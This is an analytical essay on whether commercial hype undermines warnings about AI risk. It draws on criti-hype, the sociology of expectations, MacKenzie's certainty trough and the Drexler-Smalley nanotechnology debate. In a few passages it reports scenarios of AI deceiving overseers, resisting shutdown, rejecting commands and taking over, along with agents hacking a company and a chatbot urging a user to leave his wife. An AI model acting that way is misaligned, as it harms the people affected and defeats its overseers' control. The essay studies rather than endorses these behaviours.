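# How Hype Affects the Credibility of AI Risk Warnings

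## What counts as a warning, as hype and as credibility

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and many of their current and former employees, warn that it could do great harm, from lost jobs to human extinction. Many listeners hear these warnings as advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. It is hard to discuss whether that suspicion is fair, or whether anyone acts on the warnings, while people on all sides use the words "warning", "hype" and "credibility" loosely.

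In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote in a public post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) quoted his next sentence: "This is not a marketing stunt." A month later Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be alarmist and advertising at once, "intentional or not". Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepted that the risks might be real but argued that such warnings help sell AI. Investors have put in vast sums and expect a very powerful technology in return, and customers who hear that AI could end civilization will trust it to handle office email.

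Coxon denied a motive, while Serazio described an effect, so both can be right. Neither remark bears on whether AI is likely to kill anyone.

### Warnings and hype

A risk warning is a public statement that a technology may cause serious harm, intended to change what others believe or do. A private worry does not count, even if it is well founded. Many of the disputed warnings come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

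Hype is promotion that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence presented supports. Scholars define it more precisely in different ways. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts as AI hype any performance claim or capability narrative without rigorous empirical or theoretical support, a definition that includes nearly every forecast, even sober ones. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, argues that some exaggeration is unavoidable because science always generalizes beyond its data. She counts exaggeration as hype when it overstates benefits enough to lead listeners to conclusions the evidence does not support, even if nobody lies. Her example is a 2016 Washington Post headline about Stanford researchers "stunned" by a stem-cell treatment that helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and tested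 only for safety. Its lead author cautioned against overselling the results, but in the same article described a 71-year-old wheelchair user walking again.

Intemann uses a separate word, alarmism, for the inappropriate exaggeration of risks. The distinction works well for most products, where exaggerating a danger costs the seller money. It is harder to apply to AI, because the feared harms follow from capability, which is what frontier labs sell. The same exaggerated claim about extinction can therefore be alarmism to a legislator and hype to an investor.

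The definition of hype refers to evidence *shown*, because the labs have evidence that nobody else has. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later ones months ahead. A claim may be well supported inside a company and still be hype to everyone outside until the company shows its evidence.

Neither insiders nor outsiders can check some claims yet. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of civilizational change set so far into a vague future that present evidence can hardly verify them. Its main case is artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The term fits claims about the distant future better than claims about the near future. Whether AI agents could break into a company's systems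 was still a question about the future not long ago, but in September 2026 Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS News Hour that hundreds of them had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

According to Intemann, how much evidence a warning needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found chromosomal abnormalities in mice whose plastic cages had leached bisphenol A, a chemical then common in baby bottles. Hunt warned regulators and the public based on limited animal data, and industry representatives called the warning alarmist. Someone who thinks a modest chance of harming infants justifies a warning will side with Hunt, even if they agree with the industry representatives about the data. In disputes about AI, too, people often agree on the evidence but disagree about whether it justifies a warning yet.

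### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel complained that critics, many of them fellow academics, accepted sellers' claims that a technology would change everything and merely replaced the promised benefits with dangers. The leading examples, the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, both portray social media platforms that can predict and steer what their users do. The platforms had been telling advertisers much the same thing, on weak evidence. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow uses the word. Doctorow more bluntly calls the supposed power a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching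 to investors. Critics who warn the public about this power also lend support to the claim that the platforms have it.

Vinsel also objected that such criticism displaces research into existing harms. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 follow-up in which Vinsel complained that researchers publicly decry injustice but then study the latest emerging technology, which few people use yet and which has not caused the harms they decry.

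Writers on AI soon adopted the term. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended the essay and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Vice had Vinsel as a guest on a podcast about AI doom, and introduced talk of doom as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

The most careful application is in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which deals with AI products whose advertised task may be impossible. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But people do not express emotions uniformly, so there may be no fixed signal for the software to detect. A law based on Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests but still allow it in hiring, where it can reject people for no good reason. Such a law would also lend support to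 the vendors' claim that the product works. The paper calls fears like Merkley's "wishful worries" and contrasts them with "actual agonies", such as the unfounded rejections.

All these cases assume that the seller's claim of power is false. If the claim is true, a critic who repeats it is simply reporting. Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype is therefore asserting that the technology cannot do what the speaker fears, and that assertion needs separate evidence. Psychologists have gone a long way towards providing it for emotion recognition. But AI agents can already hack companies, so the assumption is false in that case.

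AI warnings also differ from Vinsel's cases in who is speaking. Zuboff was an outsider repeating a company's boast, while Coxon had helped to train the models and did not need to take the claim from anyone else. When Vice's presenters talk of people selling something, they are accusing sellers of cunning rather than critics of gullibility, and that accusation needs its own evidence.

### Intention, effect and truth

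People in this dispute confuse what a speaker intends, how the statement affects sales and investment, and whether it is true. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

Critics of AI risk warnings have mostly attacked the motives behind them. In 2023, after company heads signed a statement about extinction, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Ramkumar told PBS News Hour that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the US president on AI, believes companies like Anthropic make such claims to promote their models, raise money and shape regulation. Defenders also focus on motives. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses an older accusation, that Elon Musk talked about AI risk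 to increase sales, and replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the accusations began. The donation is some evidence that Musk was sincere, but it doesn't show whether the warnings made his companies more valuable.

People who talk about existential risk from AI, including well-meaning academics, can serve technology companies' commercial interests without knowing it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists ways in which such talk helps these companies. It makes their products look sophisticated, encourages investment, gives executives a leading voice on regulation, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. The list consists of arguments and does not measure how large each effect is.

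People who study hype disagree about how much the motive matters. Interviewed in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), the political scientist Jascha Bareis stressed how hype spreads, and wondered whether the journalists who amplify it are aware of their part in it. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist, cared more about where hype starts and with what intent, because accountability reporting needs someone to hold responsible. Both approaches seem reasonable for their purposes, since someone estimating a share price, unlike someone looking for a culprit, doesn't need to know the motive.

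Whether a warning is true is a separate question from whether the speaker is sincere or profits from it. Proof that Anthropic profits from its warnings would not make the models any safer, though it might change how much a listener should learn from the company's word.

### Who warns, and about what

The speakers differ widely in what they stand to gain. Among company heads, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) repeats the figure. Among current staff, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Among former staff, Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to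 shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists his departure among several like it. The best-known academic to warn is Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. The campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on frontier AI research in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Arc reports that both put the odds of doom above 95%.

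People move between these groups. Hinton worked at Google until May 2023 and left to speak freely. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026 while warning that superintelligence built without better alignment could kill most people. Members of different groups also sign the same warnings. Hinton signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling for the world to rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed it too, so the list of signatories is little help to someone who trusts professors but distrusts executives.

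The harms also vary. Some warnings concern misuse, such as people using AI to design a biological weapon. Others concern job loss. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Warnings about loss of control describe a system that deceives its overseers and resists attempts to shut it down. Extinction is the most extreme outcome of losing control. Ramkumar described the usual scenario on PBS, in which models begin to improve themselves, learn to reject human commands, gain command of machines such as drones, and decide that they do not need people to reach their objectives. Employment statistics can test the warning about jobs within a few years, but nobody can wait for the corresponding data on extinction, so listeners have to rely much more on the speaker.

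### Credibility

Credibility is how far an audience treats a speaker's statement as evidence that it is true. It depends on the audience as well as the speaker, and a true statement can lack it. Credibility is also different from reach, which is how many people see the statement. Coxon's post drew many times as many views as Leike's, which made nearly the same case. Lichtenberg connects this with what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it. A cascade can amplify a true warning or a false one, so how widely a warning spreads is poor evidence of whether it is true.

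Researchers who measure credibility split it into parts. Carl Hovland and colleagues proposed two in 1953, expertise and trustworthiness. Others add goodwill, the speaker's concern for the listener or for society, though Hanimann et al. (2023) note that some scholars treat it as part of trustworthiness. A standard questionnaire by James McCroskey and Jason Teven measures competence, trustworthiness and goodwill with six items each. Each item is a seven-point scale between opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest". McCroskey insists in *Source Credibility Measures* that researchers should not add the three scores together.

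People can rate a source highly on one part of credibility but not on another. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. According to ScienceBlog, 78% thought scientists were qualified, 57% thought they were honest and 56% thought they were concerned about public well-being. So at least a fifth of respondents thought scientists were qualified but did not say they were honest.

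The same distinction applies to AI companies. Few people doubt that Amodei knows how the models work. A listener who considers a warning "fear-based marketing" doubts the company's honesty. Another may believe the warning but doubt the company's goodwill, because it is racing to build the thing it warns about. Better evidence of the danger might persuade the first listener but would probably only strengthen the second one's objection. Columbia Journalism Review reported both complaints in 2023. Critics spoke of a "credibility problem" because industry leaders were talking up the threat to seem all-powerful and responsible while pushing the technology ahead.

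Credibility matters because a true warning can prevent harm only if people heed it. Similarly, Cologna and colleagues say they study trust in scientists because it helps decision makers act on the best available evidence in a crisis. Exaggeration can reduce that trust, and Intemann argues that it does so even among people who never believed the exaggerated claims.

Misplaced trust in a warning can also do harm. In 1995 news agencies, working from an American Heart Association press release, reported that calcium channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. The reports left out that the risk mainly concerned patients who already had heart disease, and that the studies had looked at short-acting versions of the drugs in unusually high doses. Some patients believed the warning and stopped taking their medicine.

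## How a statement of danger can serve as a promise

The patients who stopped taking their medicine acted on a forecast, and would have done so whether it was right or wrong. The sociology of expectations, which European scholars developed from the 1990s, studies this effect in technology. These scholars look at what people do after hearing a forecast, such as investing, changing research topics or drafting new rules, and mostly leave aside whether it is accurate. Most of their cases are promises, but the same reasoning suggests how a warning could attract money to what it warns about.

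### Forecasts that change the present

A statement about the future is "performative" if it changes what people do now. Nerlich (2017) explains that portraying the future in a certain way prompts actions, such as investments, that bring that future about. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, borrows an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. Depositors hear that a bank is about to collapse and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it collapse.

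Technologies can also succeed because people expected them to. If one design attracts money and users, its makers learn from experience, costs fall with scale, and other companies build products that go with it. It may eventually become better than its rivals, which nobody paid to improve. Joly thinks genetically modified crops crowded out ecological farming methods in this way.

Frightening forecasts can have the same effect as promises. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined a world war fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in the 1930s, and it encouraged him to continue his research and to warn that someone had to build such a bomb before Nazi Germany did. Audétat also mentions a 1923 lecture in which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted pregnancy outside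 the womb. The lecture owes its fame to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which mocked it. Neither novelist was selling the technology he described.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Scholars call this the promise-requirement cycle, and it begins when somebody offers a technology as the answer to a problem. According to Joly, the offer is more persuasive when the problem is urgent and widely acknowledged, and when the person making the promise has a good record, has well-placed allies and dismisses the alternatives. For example, molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops in the 1980s presented conventional plant breeding as an old technique with little potential left.

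If funders accept the promise, they give the project money, and the promise becomes a shared belief that protects the work from demands for immediate results. But sponsors now expect the researchers to do what they said they could, and a general hope turns into specifications and milestones. Eventually the researchers have to show a result. According to Audétat, it can fall far short of the original promise as long as it is convincing enough for another round of funding. The researchers then make a revised promise and the cycle repeats. If the result does not convince anyone, money and enthusiasm go elsewhere, as they did when gene therapy disappointed its backers in 2000. Usually nobody is held responsible for the failure. The managers of the blood-testing company Theranos were, but only because a court found fraud.

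A promise can compel people to act even when they doubt it. Audétat writes that European officials were uneasy about the grander claims for nanotechnology but could think of no response except to fund it and stay competitive.

A warning can supply the urgent problem that begins the cycle. "Someone will build dangerous AI, so careful people should build it first" has the form that Joly describes, in which the speaker announces a problem and owns the solution. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Sam Altman, who warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI in May 2023. Another of Altman's ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and payment system for a world transformed by AI.

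A promise made through a warning of danger is also easier to keep than a promise of a specific product, such as pig hearts for transplant by a certain year. A company that warns of superintelligence only has to produce a more capable model, which it already wanted to do. If no catastrophe follows, the company can credit its own precautions.

Audétat concedes that the cycle is not always completed. Some technologies deliver results but lose their funding because the results do not excite venture capitalists, while others keep their funding for years without delivering. He attributes this to popularity, by which he means public attention, whether enthusiastic or worried. If he is right, funders may respond to a widely feared technology much as they do to a widely wanted one.

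### The certainty trough

Some audiences believe forecasts more firmly than others. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, related people's uncertainty about a technology to their distance from the work. The people who run the tests are uncertain because they have seen how much can go wrong. Outsiders who object to the technology, or are committed to a rival one, are uncertain too. The people in between, who use the results but haven't seen them produced, are the most confident. MacKenzie called their position the certainty trough because it forms a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

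Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed people in research, policy and surgery, and ran focus groups with the public. In the early 1990s, gene transfer had seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. A researcher remembered heart surgeons "talking as if at age fifty you will automatically" get a pig's heart. A government regulator said that whole organs had seemed "just round the corner", so the official committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, although implanting animal cells in the brain was another possible use.

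The immune system had more defences than the optimists had expected. By the time of the interviews, everyone agreed that the early hopes had been naive, but they disagreed about whether stem cells would also disappoint. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation thought they would not, because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells faced no such obstacle. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and attributed the optimism to people looking for money. MacKenzie's model roughly predicts this difference, since the surgeon would only use stem cells while the researcher worked close to the laboratory.

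Scientists often make the boldest claims about their own work, which seems to contradict the model. Brown and Michael answer that a scientist can occupy two roles. She knows as a researcher how shaky the results are, but when she uses them as an entrepreneur to attract investment, she is as certain as any other user. She can do this without lying or feeling any contradiction. Such scientists tend to voice doubts in private and make promises in public. This suits entrepreneurs, who gain at once if the share price rises, while investors, patients and policymakers suffer most of the harm if the technology later fails.

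AI lab staff who warn of AI risk seem to speak as both researchers and entrepreneurs. A warning about loss of control needs both a researcher's doubt ("We cannot reliably control these systems") and an entrepreneur's confidence ("These systems will soon outperform people at almost everything"). The model therefore predicts warnings that are unsure about safety but sure about capability, as many of them are.

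If the model is right, staff should also become less sure of the technology's power once they stop selling it. But Geoffrey Hinton went on warning about AI after leaving Google, and Jacob Coxon made his most alarming public claims as he was leaving Anthropic. Former employees may still own shares or want to justify their careers, so these cases are not a clean test, but they count against the idea that confidence in AI's power is just a way of selling it.

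The model fits users better. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that AI of this kind could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year", keeping the early date but omitting the possibility that it could be much later (quoted in Bareis 2026, *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*).

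### Why dark futures outsold bright ones

Audétat offers the fullest explanation of why alarming forecasts became so common. Since the Second World War, governments have awarded more and more research money by competition, and researchers compete partly by making promises. Audétat and Arie Rip, who supervised van Lente's thesis, call the result a "regime of promising", a speculative market that stands above research and affects every discipline. Three flows feed it: competitive funding, researchers applying for that funding, and the media's appetite for breakthroughs and visions of the future. Rip thinks the regime would break down if any of these dwindled or if people stopped trusting it.

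Competition has intensified between nations, between fields, and between groups within a field. Nations have competed more fiercely for technological leadership since China joined in around 2000. By estimates from the 2010s, only 13% to 17% of applications for some grants succeeded, which gives applicants little reason to make modest claims. The European Union gave about a billion euros each to the Human Brain Project and to research on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, after what Audétat describes as campaigns of promising.

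The best evidence that competition produces the promises comes from a study by Ulrike Felt, which Audétat summarizes. Felt compared how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. Although a key discovery had come from an IBM laboratory in Zurich, newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria concentrated on technical details, while American ones wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan. American universities knew their budgets depended on public support. The physics was the same everywhere, so the difference must come from who was telling the story and what they needed from it.

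Promises also have to compete for attention. Audétat takes this part of the argument from the media theorist Yves Citton. People have limited time to read or watch anything, while the internet has vastly increased the amount on offer. Being noticed has therefore become valuable in itself, and scientists and companies have learned to tell stories to get noticed.

From the 1960s to the mid-1990s, advocates of research justified it mainly by economic growth, until that argument grew stale. From the late 1990s they promised to cure cancer, defeat ageing and rebuild matter atom by atom. Audétat suggests that this future eventually became "too bright to be credible". Around 2010, as nanotechnology and human enhancement lost their appeal, venture capitalists turned to AI and to a more pessimistic story of "disruption", in which technology overturns society and many people lose out. Audétat's main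 example is a 2013 forecast that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. It spread around the world, while a more balanced 2014 report from the Pew Research Center went almost unnoticed.

The account is plausible, but there is little evidence for its central step. Audétat shows that gloomy forecasts spread widely, but cites no measurement of whether people had stopped believing cheerful ones. He suspects that the Pew report got little attention because it had no striking figures, and a cheerful forecast can have striking figures too. The labs still promote bright futures alongside gloomy ones. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicting that advanced AI could cure terrible diseases, find new energy sources and help people "colonize the galaxy".

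### Doom and salvation together

Bareis argues that this pairing is central to the excitement over ChatGPT. The study covers November 2022 to August 2024 and draws on the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 articles from The New York Times. Bareis looked in these for recurring metaphors and storylines, and found four building blocks.

The hype began by presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the model produced plausible text by prediction and could not look anything up. People then became fascinated by how uncanny chatbots seemed. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good", and the Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The press then described a battle between technology giants, with more enthusiasm than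 the companies themselves showed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Times that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.

The last building block combined the threat of apocalypse with the promise of salvation. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, but no company paused. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May, and von der Leyen repeated it to the European Parliament that September. Altman had already described the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important, "hopeful, and scary" project in human history. According to Bareis, hope and fear both made chatbots seem momentous and drew attention away from duller questions, such as who owns the models and the data.

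Bareis shows convincingly how the story was built, but says less about why people told it. Bareis describes "hypers" as opportunists who do not care whether what they say is true. The study's list of prominent figures includes Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen, but also Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academics who have spent years arguing that the danger is real. A close reading of their statements cannot establish that they are indifferent to the truth.

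*Deep Hype*, the 2025 paper by Belsunces Gonçalves, explains why excitement of this kind might last. Ordinary hype promotes an opportunity that will soon pass, and people are disappointed when it does. Hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoids this because so much about AGI is uncertain. The paper lists nine uncertainties. Four are about the technology itself (what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money), and five are about its consequences for government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics. With no agreed definition or date, nobody can say that a developer has missed a milestone. Meanwhile, fear keeps the subject urgent and lets technology leaders present themselves as guardians of the future.

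This fits the cases in which the promise-requirement cycle never closes, but the theory fits almost anything. By its account, both Andreessen, who says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down its development, feed the same hype. A theory of who profits from warnings should distinguish between the two, because investors in frontier labs would lose a great deal of money if Yudkowsky got his way.

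### A claim of danger contains a claim of power

These accounts all build on the critics' familiar point that a warning of danger also advertises power. Anyone who believes the technology is that dangerous must also believe it is capable, but they can easily believe this and do nothing about the danger. Even an investor who believes the warning completely has a reason to keep their shares. If the company succeeds, its shareholders take the profits, whereas a catastrophe would hit everyone, including people who had sold, and one investor pulling out would not stop the research. So a sincere warning that the audience understands and believes can still raise the company's value.

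Audétat gives the example of two Stanford researchers who, in 2017, presented themselves as whistleblowers and warned that deep learning could be used to tell from people's faces whether they were gay. They could not give this warning without also announcing the capability. Audétat thinks they broke an ethical taboo partly to get noticed.

A statement of danger can serve as a promise only if the danger comes from the technology working as intended. The warning Merton's depositors heard ruined their bank because it made them fear the bank would fail. The dangers of xenotransplantation were similar. A patient's body might reject the organ, or an animal disease might spread to people, and neither risk makes a pig kidney more appealing. In AI, Meta's BlenderBot gave false answers in 2022. Meta shut it down, and hardly anyone saw its errors as a sign that AI could end humanity.

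Audétat even dates the end of an earlier wave of AI gloom to real failures. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data broke. He writes that talk of disruption then died down almost overnight, but he gives no counts. The scandal is a poor example of failure, because critics accused Cambridge Analytica of helping to swing elections, which implies that its methods were powerful. The Bing chatbot's advice to Roose is ambiguous too. An engineer might call it a malfunction, but many readers saw a machine with its own desires, and the episode added to the excitement.

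So the argument applies to warnings about superintelligence, cyberattacks or mass unemployment, and hardly at all to warnings about false answers, biased decisions or crashes. A company that warned purely for commercial effect would talk about superintelligence and keep quiet about false answers. Joly found that earlier promoters of biotechnology and nanotechnology told investors that their technology was brand new, but told a worried public that it was nothing unusual. AI companies that warn the public no longer offer that reassurance. They may be more candid than those promoters, or they may have found that public alarm harms them less.

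These studies interpret texts and interviews, so they cannot establish how large the commercial effect is. Bareis acknowledges leaving out investment and share prices. Belsunces Gonçalves reports enormous funding rounds but does not separate the effect of frightening talk from that of working products. The dates in both papers suggest the products mattered more, at least at first. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and ChatGPT had 100 million users by February, before either open letter appeared. But people in the industry had already talked about dangerous AI for years, so the dates do not rule out an earlier effect of such talk.

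The critics also relied on a view of AI that now looks outdated. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as technically unfeasible. Audétat reports experts' opinion that the idea is "groundless", and notes disapprovingly that the economists behind the 47% figure took it for granted that machines would drive cars and hold conversations, which they now do. Bareis, writing later, still gives logic as an example of what chatbots are not designed for, yet AI systems now prove new mathematical theorems. Xenotransplantation also looks more feasible since surgeons began putting gene-edited pig organs into living patients in the 2020s. The idea was not absurd, although the company that expected trials in 1996 was wrong about the date and its investors lost money.

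If AI warnings are roughly right about capability, people who respond to them by investing have learned something true, and the complaint against them is that they ignored the rest of the warnings.

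## Nanotechnology: speculative dangers and measured ones

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Governments began to spend heavily on it around 2000, partly because of a vision of tiny machines that could build almost anything. Some people who took the vision seriously feared that the machines could also destroy life on Earth. Promoters of nanotechnology tried to drop this frightening part of the forecast while keeping the exciting part. Toxicologists and insurers had a more ordinary worry, that very small particles might damage people's lungs. The field therefore lets us compare a warning based on the same forecast as the sales pitch with one that was not.

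### Assemblers and grey goo

The vision came from K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined "assemblers", devices that could position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything without pollution. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he also promised near-immortality and the colonization of the solar system in the book.

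A single assembler would be nearly useless. If it placed a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to make a 12-gram diamond, which contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms. Assemblers could change the world only if they first built more assemblers. Drexler calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. If they didn't run out of raw materials, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

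Assemblers would be useful because they could copy themselves, but that ability would also make them dangerous. A machine that could use its surroundings as raw material might turn plants, animals and people into more machines. This is the "grey goo" problem, though Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers the term "global ecophagy". Drexler thought somebody would develop assemblers sooner or later. He urged society to prepare, and co-founded the Foresight Institute in California to help.

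In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger audience with his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He feared that small groups could use these technologies to kill on a huge scale without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. Joy accepted much of Drexler's forecast but, unlike Drexler, concluded that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Two years later, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of nanoparticles that kills people.

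### Paying for the vision

In January 2000, shortly before Joy's essay appeared, President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme to coordinate and expand federal research. Audétat writes that promising "crossed a threshold" once people began to advertise nanotechnology after the initiative started. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term that gathered existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. In 2004, Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, noticed that people even applied the word to materials too large to qualify, to attract attention and research money.

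Very little of this work involved assemblers, but officials made claims on the same scale. Joly quotes a December 2004 speech in which the US under secretary of commerce for technology said that nanotechnology might eliminate pollution, feed the hungry, enable the blind to see and extend human life, and that trying to halt it would therefore be unethical. These promises cover most of Drexler's list, except for the solar system. The New Atlantis argued that politicians in Washington believed they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry's lobbyist dismissed it as fantasy and had far more modest aims. It is hard to know what legislators had in mind when they voted, but officials who made such claims did little to correct any misunderstanding.

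Joly suggests that the broader the claims for a technology, the stronger the stories people tell against it. If nanotechnology could remake the material world, Joy's fears were reasonable. The field's leaders needed an argument that would dispel the fear without putting their funding at risk, and the chemist Richard Smalley gave them one when he said that assemblers were impossible.

### Drexler against Smalley

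Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He had spent a decade campaigning for a national nanotechnology programme. His interest in the subject began when he read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991.

In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". Finney (2001) posted the main passages to a mailing list. The bonds around an atom depend on the exact positions of all its neighbours, so Smalley argued that a robot inserting one atom would have to control the neighbours too, with an extra arm for each. The arms would not all fit, because they are made of atoms themselves and the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the problem of "fat fingers". The fingers would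 also be "sticky", because the atom would bond to the arm holding it and often fail to detach in the right place.

Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, and Chemical & Engineering News published it that December with three further letters. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers to hold individual atoms. He said an assembler would bring together whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held individually.

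Smalley answered that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. He then turned to the comparison with enzymes, which do precise chemistry but work in water. He argued that nothing that lives in water can make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry, so if Drexler's machines relied on enzymes, they could build little beyond flesh and bone. If Drexler meant some equally subtle chemistry without water, Smalley asked him to describe it, because such a field "has eluded us for centuries".

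In his second letter, Drexler moved the discussion from chemistry to engineering. Computers in his nanofactories would control conveyors and positioning devices, with no enzymes or roaming robots. The machinery would press molecules together at the right spot and keep them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or make something different.

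Smalley thought this was far too crude. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires the atoms to follow a particular path through many dimensions of movement. Guiding them along that path takes something very like an enzyme, which would again require water. He expected the list of reactions that Drexler's method could perform reliably to be "a very, very short list".

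Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because it refuted a machine that Drexler had not designed. His argument about reaction paths was better, since Drexler's answer concedes that only some reactions would work, and their letters could not establish how many. But it fell well short of proving Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 the US National Research Council carried one out. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to make, how fast, or with how many errors, and it recommended experiments. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, forecast that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, which counts against Kurzweil's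 timetable but doesn't settle whether one is possible in principle.

Both men had a lot at stake. Smalley directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University that had cost $33 million, according to MIT Technology Review, and he worried that talk of disaster would turn the public against the field. His last letter accused Drexler's circle of having "scared our children". He had recently spoken to about 700 school students in Houston and read the 30 best of their essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. The essays evidently upset him, but they are poor evidence of public opinion because few people write essays on nanotechnology.

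Drexler had his reputation to defend and wanted the government to fund his kind of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* announced that Smalley "Fails to Defend National Nanotech Policy". Drexler also used the danger to argue for funding. He wrote that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In this argument, the danger is the urgent problem that starts a promise-requirement cycle.

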